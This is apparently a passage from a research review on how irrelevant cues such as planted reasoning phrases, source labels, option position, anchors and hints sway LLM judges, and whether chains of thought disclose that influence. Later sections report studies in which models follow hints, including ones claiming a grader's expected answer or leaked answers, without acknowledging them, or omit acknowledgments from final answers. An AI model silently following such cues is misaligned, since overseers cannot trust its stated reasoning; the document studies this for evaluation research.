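Text that looks like reasoning might sway reasoning models, though there was no particular reason to expect it to sway earlier judges. Wang and colleagues got this idea from position bias. Training on long chains of thought exposes a model to many texts in which exploration comes first and the conclusion last, so the model might treat the second of two answers as the considered conclusion. To test this, Wang and colleagues inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it", a phrase Zhou and colleagues later used, between the two answers. This increased the preference for the second answer, an effect they named superficial reflection bias.

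The experiment only partly supports their explanation. DeepSeek-V3 has no reasoning training but showed a similar effect, which Wang and colleagues attribute to training data the DeepSeek models share. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which also has no reasoning training, was susceptible in tests by Zhou and colleagues. The bias may therefore come from training data, in which case switching off a model's reasoning would not remove it.

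A whole chain of thought is a much stronger version of the same cue. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked ten judges whether answers to factual and mathematical questions were correct. The judges saw either the answer alone or the answer with the reasoning of the model that produced it, and gave their verdicts without writing any reasoning of their own.

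Only 23% of the answers to one set of 500 factual questions were correct. For five of the judges, the table shows the share of wrong answers and the share of correct answers that each accepted, calculated from the published totals.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without and with the reasoning | Correct answers accepted, without and with the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50%, 86% | 84%, 96% |
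| Llama 3.1-70B | 58%, 74% | 94%, 94% |
| GPT-4o | 30%, 29% | 89%, 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45%, 23% | 91%, 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29%, 8% | 91%, 56% |

Tu and colleagues interpret this as a difference in ability, with the fluent argument misleading weaker judges and helping stronger ones find mistakes. As evidence, they cite accuracy, which fell from 58% to 33% for Qwen3-8B and rose from 76% to 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

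The acceptance rates suggest that the strong judges became stricter rather than better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. After seeing the reasoning, Claude accepted far fewer wrong answers, but it also rejected 44% of the correct ones, up from 9%. Being stricter raises accuracy when three quarters of the answers are wrong. One measure of how well a judge tells the two apart is the log-odds of accepting a correct answer minus the log-odds of accepting a wrong one. By this measure, none of the five judges improved, and Claude fell from 3.2 to 2.7. The displayed reasoning only made some judges more lenient and others stricter.

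The same leniency can look like an improvement when most answers are correct, as 94% were on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Seeing the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's share of right verdicts from 75% to 95%, but only because it approved 99% of the answers, including most of the wrong ones.

A judge can learn something from a visible error in a chain of thought, so the chain isn't purely a surface cue. Tu and colleagues therefore altered the chains by inserting four true sentences that had no bearing on the answer, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. When these sentences came at the start of the reasoning, the share of answers accepted fell from 91% to 61% for Qwen3-8B and from 49% to 18% for GPT-4o. For DeepSeek-V3.1 it fell from 24% to 1%, although 45% of the answers in this sample were correct. The same sentences had less effect on Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o at the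 end of the reasoning, where the two models accepted 86% and 39% of answers.

A judge that rejects almost every answer once the solver digresses into astronomy is no longer assessing the answers, though some distrust of such a solver could be defended. The quality of the imitation also affects the verdicts. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the chains, every judge became more willing to accept the answers, including the judges that had been stricter with Qwen3-8B's chains.

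Because of the cost, Tu and colleagues left out judges that produce their own chain of thought. It is therefore still unknown whether this reasoning would protect a judge from being swayed by another model's. The question matters because the answers that judges now grade often come from reasoning models.

### Source labels

Models might respond as people do to another cue, a label that says who wrote an answer. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on the same material. The researchers showed 505 people news comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. Each participant saw either no label or the same label on every comment (written by a human, by an AI, by a human with AI assistance, or by an AI with human assistance), and rated how logical each comment was from 1 to 5.

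Participants rated fallacious comments more favorably when they believed a human had written them, giving them an average of 3.35, compared with 2.53 under the AI label and 2.40 without a label. They rated comments without a fallacy similarly under every label. Participants who saw either of the two human-led labels finished about three minutes sooner than the others, which Nahar and colleagues take as a sign of heuristic processing.

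GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under the same labels. Their ratings differed slightly between labels overall, but no two labels differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, and the labels did not change how the models treated fallacies. Asking for a chain of thought did not change this pattern. The labels had almost no effect under the ordinary prompt, so there was little for reasoning to displace.

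The models resisted the label, but they distinguished fallacies from sound comments less sharply than people did. People who saw no label rated fallacies about 1.4 points below sound comments. The gap was 1.2 points for Gemini and 0.7 for GPT-5.2 and Claude.

The result does not carry over to every label. Knowing whether a human or an AI wrote a comment gives a judge little information about its logic, whereas the name of a respected model or an expert suggests competence. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B became more consistent under almost every change that Jayarao and colleagues made to the Chat Hard pairs. The exception was a note naming one assistant as Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert, where reasoning reduced consistency from 85.7% to 83.7%. That is a small change in a single category, but it occurred on the pairs where content gives the least guidance and a judge is most tempted to rely on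 a name.

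## Switching reasoning on and lengthening it in other judgments

Most comparisons of judges only switch reasoning on or off. In other tasks, researchers have also varied how long a model reasons, or measured the length and looked for a link with bias. More reasoning has not reliably reduced the influence of irrelevant features in these tasks. The clearest exception is a numerical estimation task in which models were less biased at higher effort settings.

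### Managerial decisions

Kraishan tested whether six biases documented in people shrink as a model reasons longer. In anchoring, an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. In framing, a choice changes when the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains. The other four are loss aversion, escalation of commitment (sticking with a failing plan because of what one has already put into it), availability (judging by what comes easily to mind) and confirmation bias.

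The test used 30 short managerial scenarios, five for each bias, from an existing benchmark. Each scenario has a plain version and a version with the manipulation, such as an added number. The model answers both on a scale with 7 or 11 options. Seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen answered every version ten times at each setting, for a total of 12,350 calls.

The bias score is the difference between a model's average answers to the two versions, as a share of the scale, so a score of 0.1 is one point on the 11-point scale. The score is positive if the manipulation moves the model the same way it moves people, and negative if the opposite way. Kraishan ignored the sign for the main comparison.

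The amount of reasoning was difficult to control. Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, and logged how many reasoning tokens each call used.

| Requested limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
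| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Raising the reasoning limit eightfold, from 1,024 to 8,192, lengthened Claude's reasoning by 42% and that of the other models by less than 10%. Claude's reasoning stayed within every limit and far below the larger ones. OpenRouter converts the limit into an effort level for OpenAI's models, and all three limits evidently produced the same level for GPT-5.1. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 exceeded the 1,024 limit in 79% and 52% of calls. Both also reasoned when the limit was zero, so their non-reasoning counterparts, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Instruct, served as the baseline.

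The reasoning models were no less biased than the models without reasoning. Their average score was 0.031 higher, about a third of a point on the 11-point scale, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.157, 95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074).

The difference isn't significant, but the interval allows a reduction of at most 0.01. If reasoning had removed the effect of the manipulations, the difference would have been close to −0.25, because the models without reasoning in the DeepSeek, OpenAI and Qwen families scored between 0.24 and 0.29. Reasoning may still have reduced one bias and increased another.

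The score has two weaknesses that affect this comparison. First, because it ignores the sign, random variation looks like bias. If a model's answers to both versions typically varied by one point on the 11-point scale, ten runs of each would give an unbiased model an average score of about 0.04. A model whose answers became more variable when it reasoned would therefore seem slightly more biased.

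The other weakness is that some of the measured effects may be sensible. The largest effect, −0.586 for loss aversion, means the models moved strongly in the opposite direction to people. Kraishan notes that a decision-maker who maximised expected value would show the same reversal. If so, the two versions of these scenarios differ in something that matters to the decision, and responding to it isn't a bias. Anchoring is the closest of the six to a surface cue, because the added number has no bearing on the right estimate.

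### Longer reasoning and the persistence of anchoring

Kraishan tested the effect of length by relating each model's bias to the number of reasoning tokens it used. No model's bias fell reliably as it reasoned longer. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged between 0 and about 800 tokens, depending on the scenario and setting, and its bias rose by an estimated 0.003 per doubling of tokens (p = 0.259). GPT-5.1 became slightly more biased (0.008 per doubling, p = 0.018), but it used almost the same number of tokens whenever it reasoned, so this result mostly reflects the difference between reasoning and not reasoning.

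The results for the two models that reasoned longest are much less conclusive. Qwen3's bias fell by an estimated 0.066 per doubling of reasoning length (p = 0.213). Its average length ranged from 534 to 3,440 tokens, or about 2.7 doublings, so a fall at that rate would remove 0.18 of an average bias of 0.30. The data therefore can't rule out that longer reasoning substantially reduced Qwen3's bias, although another analysis of the same data, which fitted a separate slope for each scenario, found no such trend.

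Anchoring persisted in all seven models. The irrelevant number moved answers towards itself by 0.163 on average, or 1.6 points on the 11-point scale. The effect was weakest in Qwen3 with reasoning (0.11) and strongest in the Claude model without it (0.20), so reasoning may have helped a little, but it came nowhere near removing the effect. None of the six biases changed reliably with reasoning length once Kraishan corrected for the number of tests.

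Dilution would also have lowered this score, because a model that gave more weight to the rest of the scenario would move less towards the anchor even if it still took the anchor into account. But these scenarios require judgment calls and may contain little that reasoning can work out. They resemble the ambiguous items for which several dual-process theories predict that a cue will still affect the answer after careful thought, so the result is evidence mainly against the popular version of those theories.

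Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell in all five anchoring scenarios and in five of the seven models, though it rose slightly in DeepSeek-V3. The average reduction was 0.015, about a tenth of the anchoring effect, and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Kraishan contrasts this with additional reasoning, which didn't reliably change anchoring. The contrast is weak, because the tests of reasoning could easily have missed a change that small.

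With only five scenarios per bias, an effect can have the same direction in every model and still not be significant. The reasoning was also short for a test of whether long deliberation helps. The longest averages were around 3,400 tokens, and Claude and GPT-5.1, the two models that provide same-weights comparisons, averaged less than about 800.

Results on a larger benchmark are more favourable to reasoning. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* uses 470 items covering 11 biases. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, gave the tempting wrong answer less often overall than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though such results depended on the scoring method and the items included. Some items have an answer that a model can derive. In the conjunction fallacy, for instance, people judge a combination of two things more likely than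 one of them alone, which is mathematically impossible. Reasoning can help more with such items than with a managerial judgment call.

### Position in multiple choice and long documents

Position is a cleaner cue than most of Kraishan's manipulations, because moving an option never changes whether it is right. Xiao Wang (2026) studied position in multiple-choice questions and found that models showed more position bias where they had reasoned for longer. The partial correlations, which adjust for other variables, ranged from 0.11 to 0.41, so length accounted for about 1% to 17% of the remaining variation in position bias.

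Wang also cut chains of thought off at different points and had the model continue from there. The share of continuations that switched to an option in a position the model favoured rose from 16% to 32% as the cut came later. This is better evidence than a correlation because the experiment intervenes on the reasoning. But a cut several thousand tokens in is possible only in a long chain, and long chains tend to come from hard questions. Separating the effect of length from that of difficulty would require making early and late cuts in the same chains.

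Wang argues that reasoning replaces one position bias with another. A model loses the preference it has when it answers directly and acquires one that builds up as it reasons. However, Wang's largest model, with 671 billion parameters, had almost no position bias overall, which limits how much this matters in practice. That result could also occur without any change in the weight given to position, since a model that can answer nearly all the questions correctly has few close calls in which position could affect its choice.

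Reasoning seems to reduce position bias when the position is a document's place among several. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on questions whose answers had to be found among several documents. When the models reasoned, their performance depended less on where the relevant document appeared. The paper concludes that spending more tokens on reasoning is an effective general remedy for position bias. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a task in which the main risk is overlooking a document. A model that writes out what it has found can then look for what is missing, but this may help less when a judge chooses between two answers, because it has usually read both.

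Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured position effects in log-odds, the unit of cue weight. Their models chose between investments described by an expected return and a standard deviation, such as 5% and 10% against 12% and 20%, and replied with a single letter. Moving an option could change the value a model assigned it, but this changed the model's choice only when it was nearly indifferent. A test with one clearly superior investment would not have detected the effect, for the same reason that clear conflict items can fail to reveal a cue that still influences a judge.

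Buchanan and Foster also estimated position bias with and without a chain of thought in four small models. Their scale parameter, which converts differences in value into log-odds, generally rose with a chain of thought. The models' choices therefore also became more sensitive to return and risk, so the raw position estimates in the two conditions are not directly comparable. Dividing each estimate by the corresponding scale parameter would give the equivalent of the ratio of cue weight to content weight.

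### Why length and bias can go together

Length and position bias could be correlated even if reasoning for longer had no effect on bias. Suppose position has a cue weight of 1 on every question. On easy questions, where the content weight is 4, a model is right 99% of the time when the correct option is in its favoured position and 95% of the time when it isn't. On hard questions, where the content weight is 0, the figures are 73% and 27%. If the model writes 300 tokens on the easy questions and 3,000 on the hard ones, position will have a much larger effect on accuracy where the reasoning is longer. Adjusting for accuracy helps, but accuracy measured over a few runs is only a rough guide to difficulty.

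A cue can also make the reasoning longer. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The First Impression Problem* that reasoning models form a quick guess on reading a question and reflect excessively when their reasoning contradicts it. They estimated the guess by making the model answer directly, then split the questions into halves by how far the guess was from the answer the model reached by reasoning. On a character-counting task, DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 736 tokens in the half with the larger gaps and 557 in the other. The increase was at least 21% across the paper's models and tasks. If a planted citation draws a judge's first guess towards the wrong answer, the judge may reason for longer because its reasoning contradicts that guess, and the extra length would then be a symptom of the citation's influence.

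Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found the opposite correlation in *Value Leakage* and explained why it may also mislead. They asked models to estimate hard-to-check quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. A note in the prompt said the user had a bet with a friend and would donate to a good cause if the estimate landed on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it landed on the other. The threshold was the model's median estimate without the note. The good side was above the threshold in half of the prompts and below it in the rest, so a model that ignored the bet would land on the good side 50% of the time.

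The bet has no bearing on how many spots giraffes have, so it fits the definition of a surface cue, though it works through the model's preference for good outcomes. Betley and colleagues take the share of estimates that fall on the favoured side, subtract 50%, and double the result to get a bias score from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, meaning around 90% of their estimates fell on the favoured side. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16.

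Across five groups of each model's runs, sorted by reasoning length, longer reasoning went with less bias in most models, but not in the Qwen models or Gemini 2.5. For Claude Opus 4.7, the pattern held within eight of the nine estimation questions, so it didn't come from mixing questions that need different amounts of reasoning.

But most models also reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the bad side of the threshold. They wrote more words and tried more estimates, as if looking for a better number. The first estimate strongly influenced the final answer. Claude Opus 4.8 finished on the good side in 92% of the runs that started there and in 48% of the runs that started on the bad side.

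These figures are enough to produce the correlation. Reasoning moved 48% of the runs that began on the bad side to the good side, and only 8% of the others in the opposite direction. If all the runs that began on the good side were short and all the others were long, the short runs would have a bias of 0.84 and the long ones −0.04. Longer reasoning would then go with lower bias across runs, even though the additional reasoning had increased the share of estimates that favoured the good cause.

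The estimates within each chain of thought support this account. In every model, the first estimate was less biased than the final answer. With Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort, the typical first estimates under the two versions of the bet differed by 8% of the threshold, and the typical last estimates by 24%. This looks like steering, in which the cue affects which revisions the model makes. In other models, noise in the early estimates explains part of the pattern, because it initially hides which side of the threshold a model favours.

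Betley and colleagues therefore warn against reading the correlation as evidence that longer reasoning prevents bias. The effort settings provide better evidence for that. Higher effort led to less bias in the estimation task, and also in a task where models had to choose at random between two leisure activities but tended to pick the one they preferred. The experimenter chooses the effort setting before the model produces any estimate, so an unwelcome first estimate can't affect that choice. This result is compatible with a model drifting towards the good cause within each high-effort run, as long as it ends up less biased than at low effort.

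This is a causal effect of the setting, but not necessarily of the additional tokens. Developers train models to respond to effort settings, and a high setting may change how a model approaches a question from the first sentence of its reasoning. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) point out that a shorter chain of thought may show only that the model stopped sooner, so they compare paired runs of the same question after equal amounts of reasoning. Applying their method to the giraffe question could show whether high-effort runs are already less biased after the first 500 tokens or become so later.

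*Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that longer reasoning went with slightly fewer correct answers on three social stereotype benchmarks. The correlations between length and accuracy ranged from −0.15 to −0.23, so length accounted for 2% to 5% of the variation in accuracy.

What the model does with the additional text may matter more. *BiasTrace* (2026) found excessive deliberation, which it calls overthinking, in some of the Qwen3 models' chains of thought. These chains averaged 885 tokens, compared with 378 for the others. With length held constant, the odds of a biased output were still about 2.5 times as high when the model overthought. Longer chains were also more often biased. The Qwen models were among the exceptions in *Value Leakage* too. But the analysis was observational, so overthinking could be a response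 to questions on which the model already leaned towards a stereotype.

### Predictions about matched people

Switching reasoning on can also make verdicts less stable. Pan and colleagues had three models predict, with thinking on and off, whether a person earns more than $50,000, will reoffend within two years or will default on a credit card. The models judged pairs of profiles that differed only in sex or race.

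Sex and race aren't surface cues in the narrow sense, because they may be statistically related to the outcome. Women earn less than men on average, for example, so a model could use sex to predict income more accurately. The objection is that this would be unfair even if the information were useful. The experiment still bears on displacement, because it shows how thinking affects the influence of a detail that should make no difference.

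Each pair of profiles falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the two predictions agree when the model thinks and whether they agree when it doesn't. The table gives the totals for all three models and three tasks.

| | Predictions agree with thinking | Predictions differ with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions agree without thinking | 37,208 (unaffected) | 3,508 (created by thinking) |
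| Predictions differ without thinking | 620 (resolved by thinking) | 68 (remaining) |

Thinking created nearly six times as many disagreements as it resolved, and created more than it resolved in all nine combinations of model and task. Pan and colleagues attribute this imbalance largely to the much greater number of pairs that agreed to begin with. Thinking resolved 90% of the 688 existing disagreements and split just 8.6% of the more than 40,000 pairs that had agreed. Overall, the share of pairs receiving different predictions still rose from 1.7% to 8.6%.

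It isn't clear how much of this increase is bias. The models ran at temperature zero, where the same prompt should always produce the same text, so Pan and colleagues conclude that random sampling can't explain the result. However, changing "he" to "she" can alter one early word in a chain of thought, which may change everything after it. Changing the person's age by a year might produce different answers in just as many pairs. Without that comparison, the count mixes the influence of sex and race with a general sensitivity to small changes in the prompt.

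The direction of the new disagreements helps to separate bias from instability. If thinking had increased a consistent bias, one group should get the "yes" prediction in most of the split pairs. The "yes" went to the male or white profile in 1,638 pairs and to the female or non-white profile in 1,870. This near-even split suggests that much of the increase is instability, but there are clear exceptions. When QwQ-32B predicted reoffending, thinking created 351 disagreements, and in 269 of them the model predicted that only the non-white person would reoffend. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B leaned the same way by 116 to 63, whereas Qwen3-32B was almost evenly split, at 174 to 170.

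Comparing only the overall rates for each group would miss most of these disagreements, because those that favour one group cancel out those that favour the other. Thinking increased the disparity in overall rates between groups in four of the nine combinations, reduced it in four and left it about the same in one. This may be one reason earlier studies have produced conflicting results on whether reasoning makes models fairer.

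Pan and colleagues also measured how the difference in the probability of "yes" between two matched profiles changes as the model reasons. They divided each chain of thought into ten equal segments. For each segment, they gave the model the profile and the reasoning up to the end of that segment, closed the thinking section, and recorded the probability of "yes".

In pairs where thinking led to different predictions for the two profiles, the average gap grew steadily until the models were almost certain of opposite answers. In pairs that ended in agreement, the gap stayed small or shrank. Pan and colleagues describe one profile's prediction staying the same while the other's changes. This follows from how the pairs were sorted, because if two yes-or-no predictions start out the same and end up different, exactly one of them must have changed.

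The gradual growth doesn't follow from the sorting, so it is more informative. It could mean that small differences accumulate as the model reasons, as in steering. But an average of sudden changes at different points would look equally gradual, and curves for individual pairs would help distinguish the two. Each profile also appears with its own reasoning at every depth, so the gap combines any direct effect of sex or race with its effect through the reasoning. Swapping the reasoning between the two profiles, as in a transplant test, would separate these effects.

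### Reasoning towards the expected answer

Reasoning seems to help less when the truth is surprising. Yanjie He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, built a benchmark from 40 published policy studies and classified each result as obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive. In one counter-intuitive result, more parents picked up their children late after daycare centres introduced fines for doing so. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 predicted the results under five prompts, ten times each.

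On the 26 cases where the models had to say whether something increased, decreased or stayed the same, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points when the result was obvious and by 13.8 points when it was counter-intuitive. Accuracy on the counter-intuitive cases rose from 70% to 84%. The published averages imply that accuracy on the obvious cases started at about the same level, between 69% and 74%, and rose to at least 96%, so a ceiling effect can't explain the smaller gain on the counter-intuitive cases.

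If we treat the expected answer as a cue, its apparent weight rose from about 0 without step-by-step reasoning to at least 0.8 with it. That calculation assumes the obvious and counter-intuitive cases are otherwise equally difficult, which is doubtful with only 13 obvious and 8 counter-intuitive cases. The classification is also uncertain, since the three people who checked it agreed only modestly. He's regression, which includes all 40 cases, also shows a smaller benefit for counter-intuitive results. But 13 of its 21 counter-intuitive cases are yes-or-no questions, which the models almost always answered correctly, leaving little room to improve.

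He interprets the result as a partial failure to suppress intuition. The prompt's instruction to list causal mechanisms before answering may also have contributed. The most familiar mechanism is that a fine makes lateness more expensive, which points to the wrong answer. A model can reason sensibly from there and still answer incorrectly, because the question gives no indication that parents would treat the fine as a price for staying late.

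Another of the five prompts added a surface cue, a made-up consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect. Accuracy on the same 26 cases fell from 72% to 34%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Combining this prompt with step-by-step reasoning would have tested directly whether reasoning protects a model from a false consensus, but he didn't do this. On the yes-or-no questions, the consensus often happened to support the right answer, so it appeared to do much less harm.

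## What the written reasoning says about the cue

Researchers have also looked for a cue's influence in the chain of thought itself. They have repeatedly found that models follow a cue without mentioning it, but how often this happens depends on the model, the cue and the method of counting.

### The acknowledgment rate

In the standard design, the experimenter asks the same question with and without a planted cue, and keeps the cases where the model switched to the answer that the cue favours. The measure is then:

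acknowledgment rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue ÷ all switched answers

Suppose the invented book by Hallam makes a judge switch to the wrong answer on 50 items, and the judge gives the book as a reason on 10 of them. The judge's acknowledgment rate is then 20%.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they biased prompts in ways such as attributing an answer to an authority or arranging the worked examples so that the correct answers followed a positional pattern. Models changed their answers accordingly but never mentioned these features in their chains of thought.

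In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the design to reasoning models, adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints in 25% of the cases where they changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, could teach models to exploit hints more often, but the trained models acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

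Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and more explicit versions of the same six hints. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. The table shows how many answers switched and how often two classifiers found an acknowledgment of the hint.

| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the keyword method |
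|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Tags in the prompt list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone found this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| The hinted option comes first | 186 | – | – |

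The two classifiers differ most on the professor hint, the one closest to the authority cue in tests of judges. The keyword method accepts any chain of thought with a phrase such as "the professor believes" and sends only the rest to a panel of three language models. The other classifier, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The most likely explanation for the gap is that models nearly always mentioned the professor but presented the professor's opinion as a reason only about half the time.

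Claude Sonnet 4 found an acknowledgment in 69.7% of the switched answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably score higher. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Acknowledgment rates therefore depend on the hint and the classifier as well as the model, so comparing them between studies is not very informative.

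Some of the switches probably had nothing to do with the hint. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, and counted any change to the hinted option as influenced. Reasoning that the hint didn't affect need not mention it, so chance switches lower the measured acknowledgment rate. Moving the hinted option to first place produced only 186 switches in 5,976 runs, a rough estimate of how many occur by chance. If the hint about an earlier conversation also came with 186 chance switches, models acknowledged that hint in about 50% of the switches it caused, not 35.5%.

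Young also searched the thinking passages and the final answers separately for keywords that acknowledge the cue. On average, models used them in about 87.5% of the thinking passages but only 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93% of its thinking passages and in none of its answers. Young suggests that models suppress these acknowledgments, but a simpler explanation is that a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will miss most acknowledgments.

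### Judges that explain themselves afterwards

Tests of judges have mostly examined short justifications rather than full chains of thought. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between two answers to a factual question or two short stories, with 100 pairs of each. Labels dated one text to 2025 and the other to 1950, or attributed the texts to a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source. The researchers then swapped the labels.

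On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it had the newer date and 42% of the time when it had the older one, a shift of 30 percentage points. On the stories, the shift was 16 points. Gemini's choices shifted by 16 points on the factual questions and 4 on the stories. Both judges responded more to the date on factual questions, where it can be fair evidence because an explanation from 1950 may be out of date.

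Marioriyad and colleagues also report that the judges ranked sources in the order expert, human, language model, unknown. The evidence for ranking expert above human is limited and indirect. The researchers tested the expert label only with GPT-4o, on factual questions and against an unknown source, where it shifted choices by 18 points. The human label shifted them by 7 points in the same setting. Most of the other source effects were 3 to 7 points, which could easily be due to chance with 100 pairs. The clearest exceptions were in the stories, where labelling a text as human-written rather than machine-written shifted Gemini's choices by 22 points and GPT-4o's by 16.

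None of the justifications mentioned a label, but the prompt told the judge to give its choice before its reason, so the reason could not have shaped the choice. The result shows that a judge can leave an influential label out of its explanation, but does not show whether it would also do so in reasoning written before the verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash can reason before it answers, but the researchers examined only the justification.

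A larger follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), again asked for the choice before the reason. On factual questions, four of its six judges never mentioned the dates. Gemma-3-27B mentioned them in 46% of its justifications and Qwen3-235B in 57%, yet swapping the dates shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points. On the stories, the shifts were almost as large, at 31 and 29 points, but the two judges mentioned the dates in 0% and 5% of justifications. These percentages cover all justifications, including those for choices that the dates did not change, so they don't measure how often the judges acknowledged the dates when the dates did change their choices.

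Judges mention the cue less often when comparing stories than when answering factual questions, which suggests that they mention it when it sounds like a good reason for their choice. "This answer is more current" sounds like a good reason to prefer an answer about science, but an odd reason to prefer a story.

### Which cues models acknowledge

In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Large (Vision) Language Models*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) reached a similar explanation by testing cues of varying subtlety. They placed a pattern in the worked examples before each question. In the easy version, the correct answers shared a cultural reference, a historical period or an alarming tone. In the medium version, an asterisk marked each correct option, and in the difficult version, the correct option always came first.

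Models with reasoning training acknowledged the easy and medium cues somewhat more often than other models, but both groups rarely acknowledged the difficult cue. The reasoning models were about as susceptible to the cues as the others, even though they acknowledged them more often.

The same researchers tested models that can process images. When asked to tell water birds from land birds, the models often relied on the photograph's background, and acknowledged this in 41% to 94% of the relevant cases. When asked whether a celebrity was blond, they almost never acknowledged relying on gender, although many mentioned it. The size of the effect can't explain this difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 7 points when the background was misleading and by 5 when gender was, but it acknowledged relying on the background 70% of the time and never acknowledged relying on gender.

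This suggests that a judge's written reasoning will reveal least about position bias, because a judge can defend preferring an answer that cites a book or gives more detail, but can hardly defend preferring an answer because it came second.

Balasubramanian and colleagues found that reasoning models acknowledged cues more often when the cues pointed to the wrong answer. Young cites a more extreme result by Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that follows a helpful hint can usually find a good argument for the answer, so it doesn't need to mention the hint. Results on conflict items may therefore overstate how openly a judge reports its cues.

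Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, set a stricter standard. A model had to state that it had decided to adapt its answer to the cue, not just mention the cue. The cues indicated a user's preferences, such as a political leaning. Some prompts stated the preference outright, while others included raw emails or notes and left the model to infer it. This information appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool the model had supposedly called.

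All 15 models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, stated the decision more often when the preference was explicit and when it came from the user. Moving a preference from the user's message to a tool lowered this rate by 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and by 77 points for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

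These models were answering questions rather than judging, and adapting to a user can be appropriate. Some answers may also have matched the preference by coincidence. Still, authority can reach a judge in both forms, as a note that an expert wrote the answer or as prose that merely sounds expert. If the result carries over to judging, the written reasoning will mention the note more often than the expert-sounding prose.

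Gema and colleagues also measure the share of all answers in which a model follows a cue without saying so. This avoids a flaw in the acknowledgment rate, which doesn't account for how often the model follows the cue. Suppose one judge follows a cue on 50% of items and acknowledges it in 80% of those cases, while another follows it on 10% and acknowledges it in 20% of those cases. The first has the higher acknowledgment rate, but it silently follows the cue on 10% of all items, compared with 8% for the second.

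### What a mention or an omission implies

A cue may or may not appear in the reasoning, and the verdict may or may not move towards the cue. Each of the four combinations has more than one possible explanation.

| | Verdict moved towards the cue | Verdict did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the cue | The judge gave in to the cue, or used it with good reason | The judge rejected the cue, or the content outweighed it |
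| Reasoning omits the cue | The cue acted directly, steered the reasoning, or the change was chance | The cue had no weight, or the content outweighed it |

The bottom right cell is the easiest to mistake for displacement. When reasoning only dilutes a cue, most verdicts stay the same, and the judge might never mention the cue. The cue would then appear to have no influence, but it would still change the verdict in close cases.

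An explicit rejection is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive. A judge may write that it can't verify Hallam's book and will ignore it, when the density argument would have led to the same verdict anyway. The judge may also still be influenced by a cue it has rejected in writing, just as a model can question a false statistic and still trust its source.

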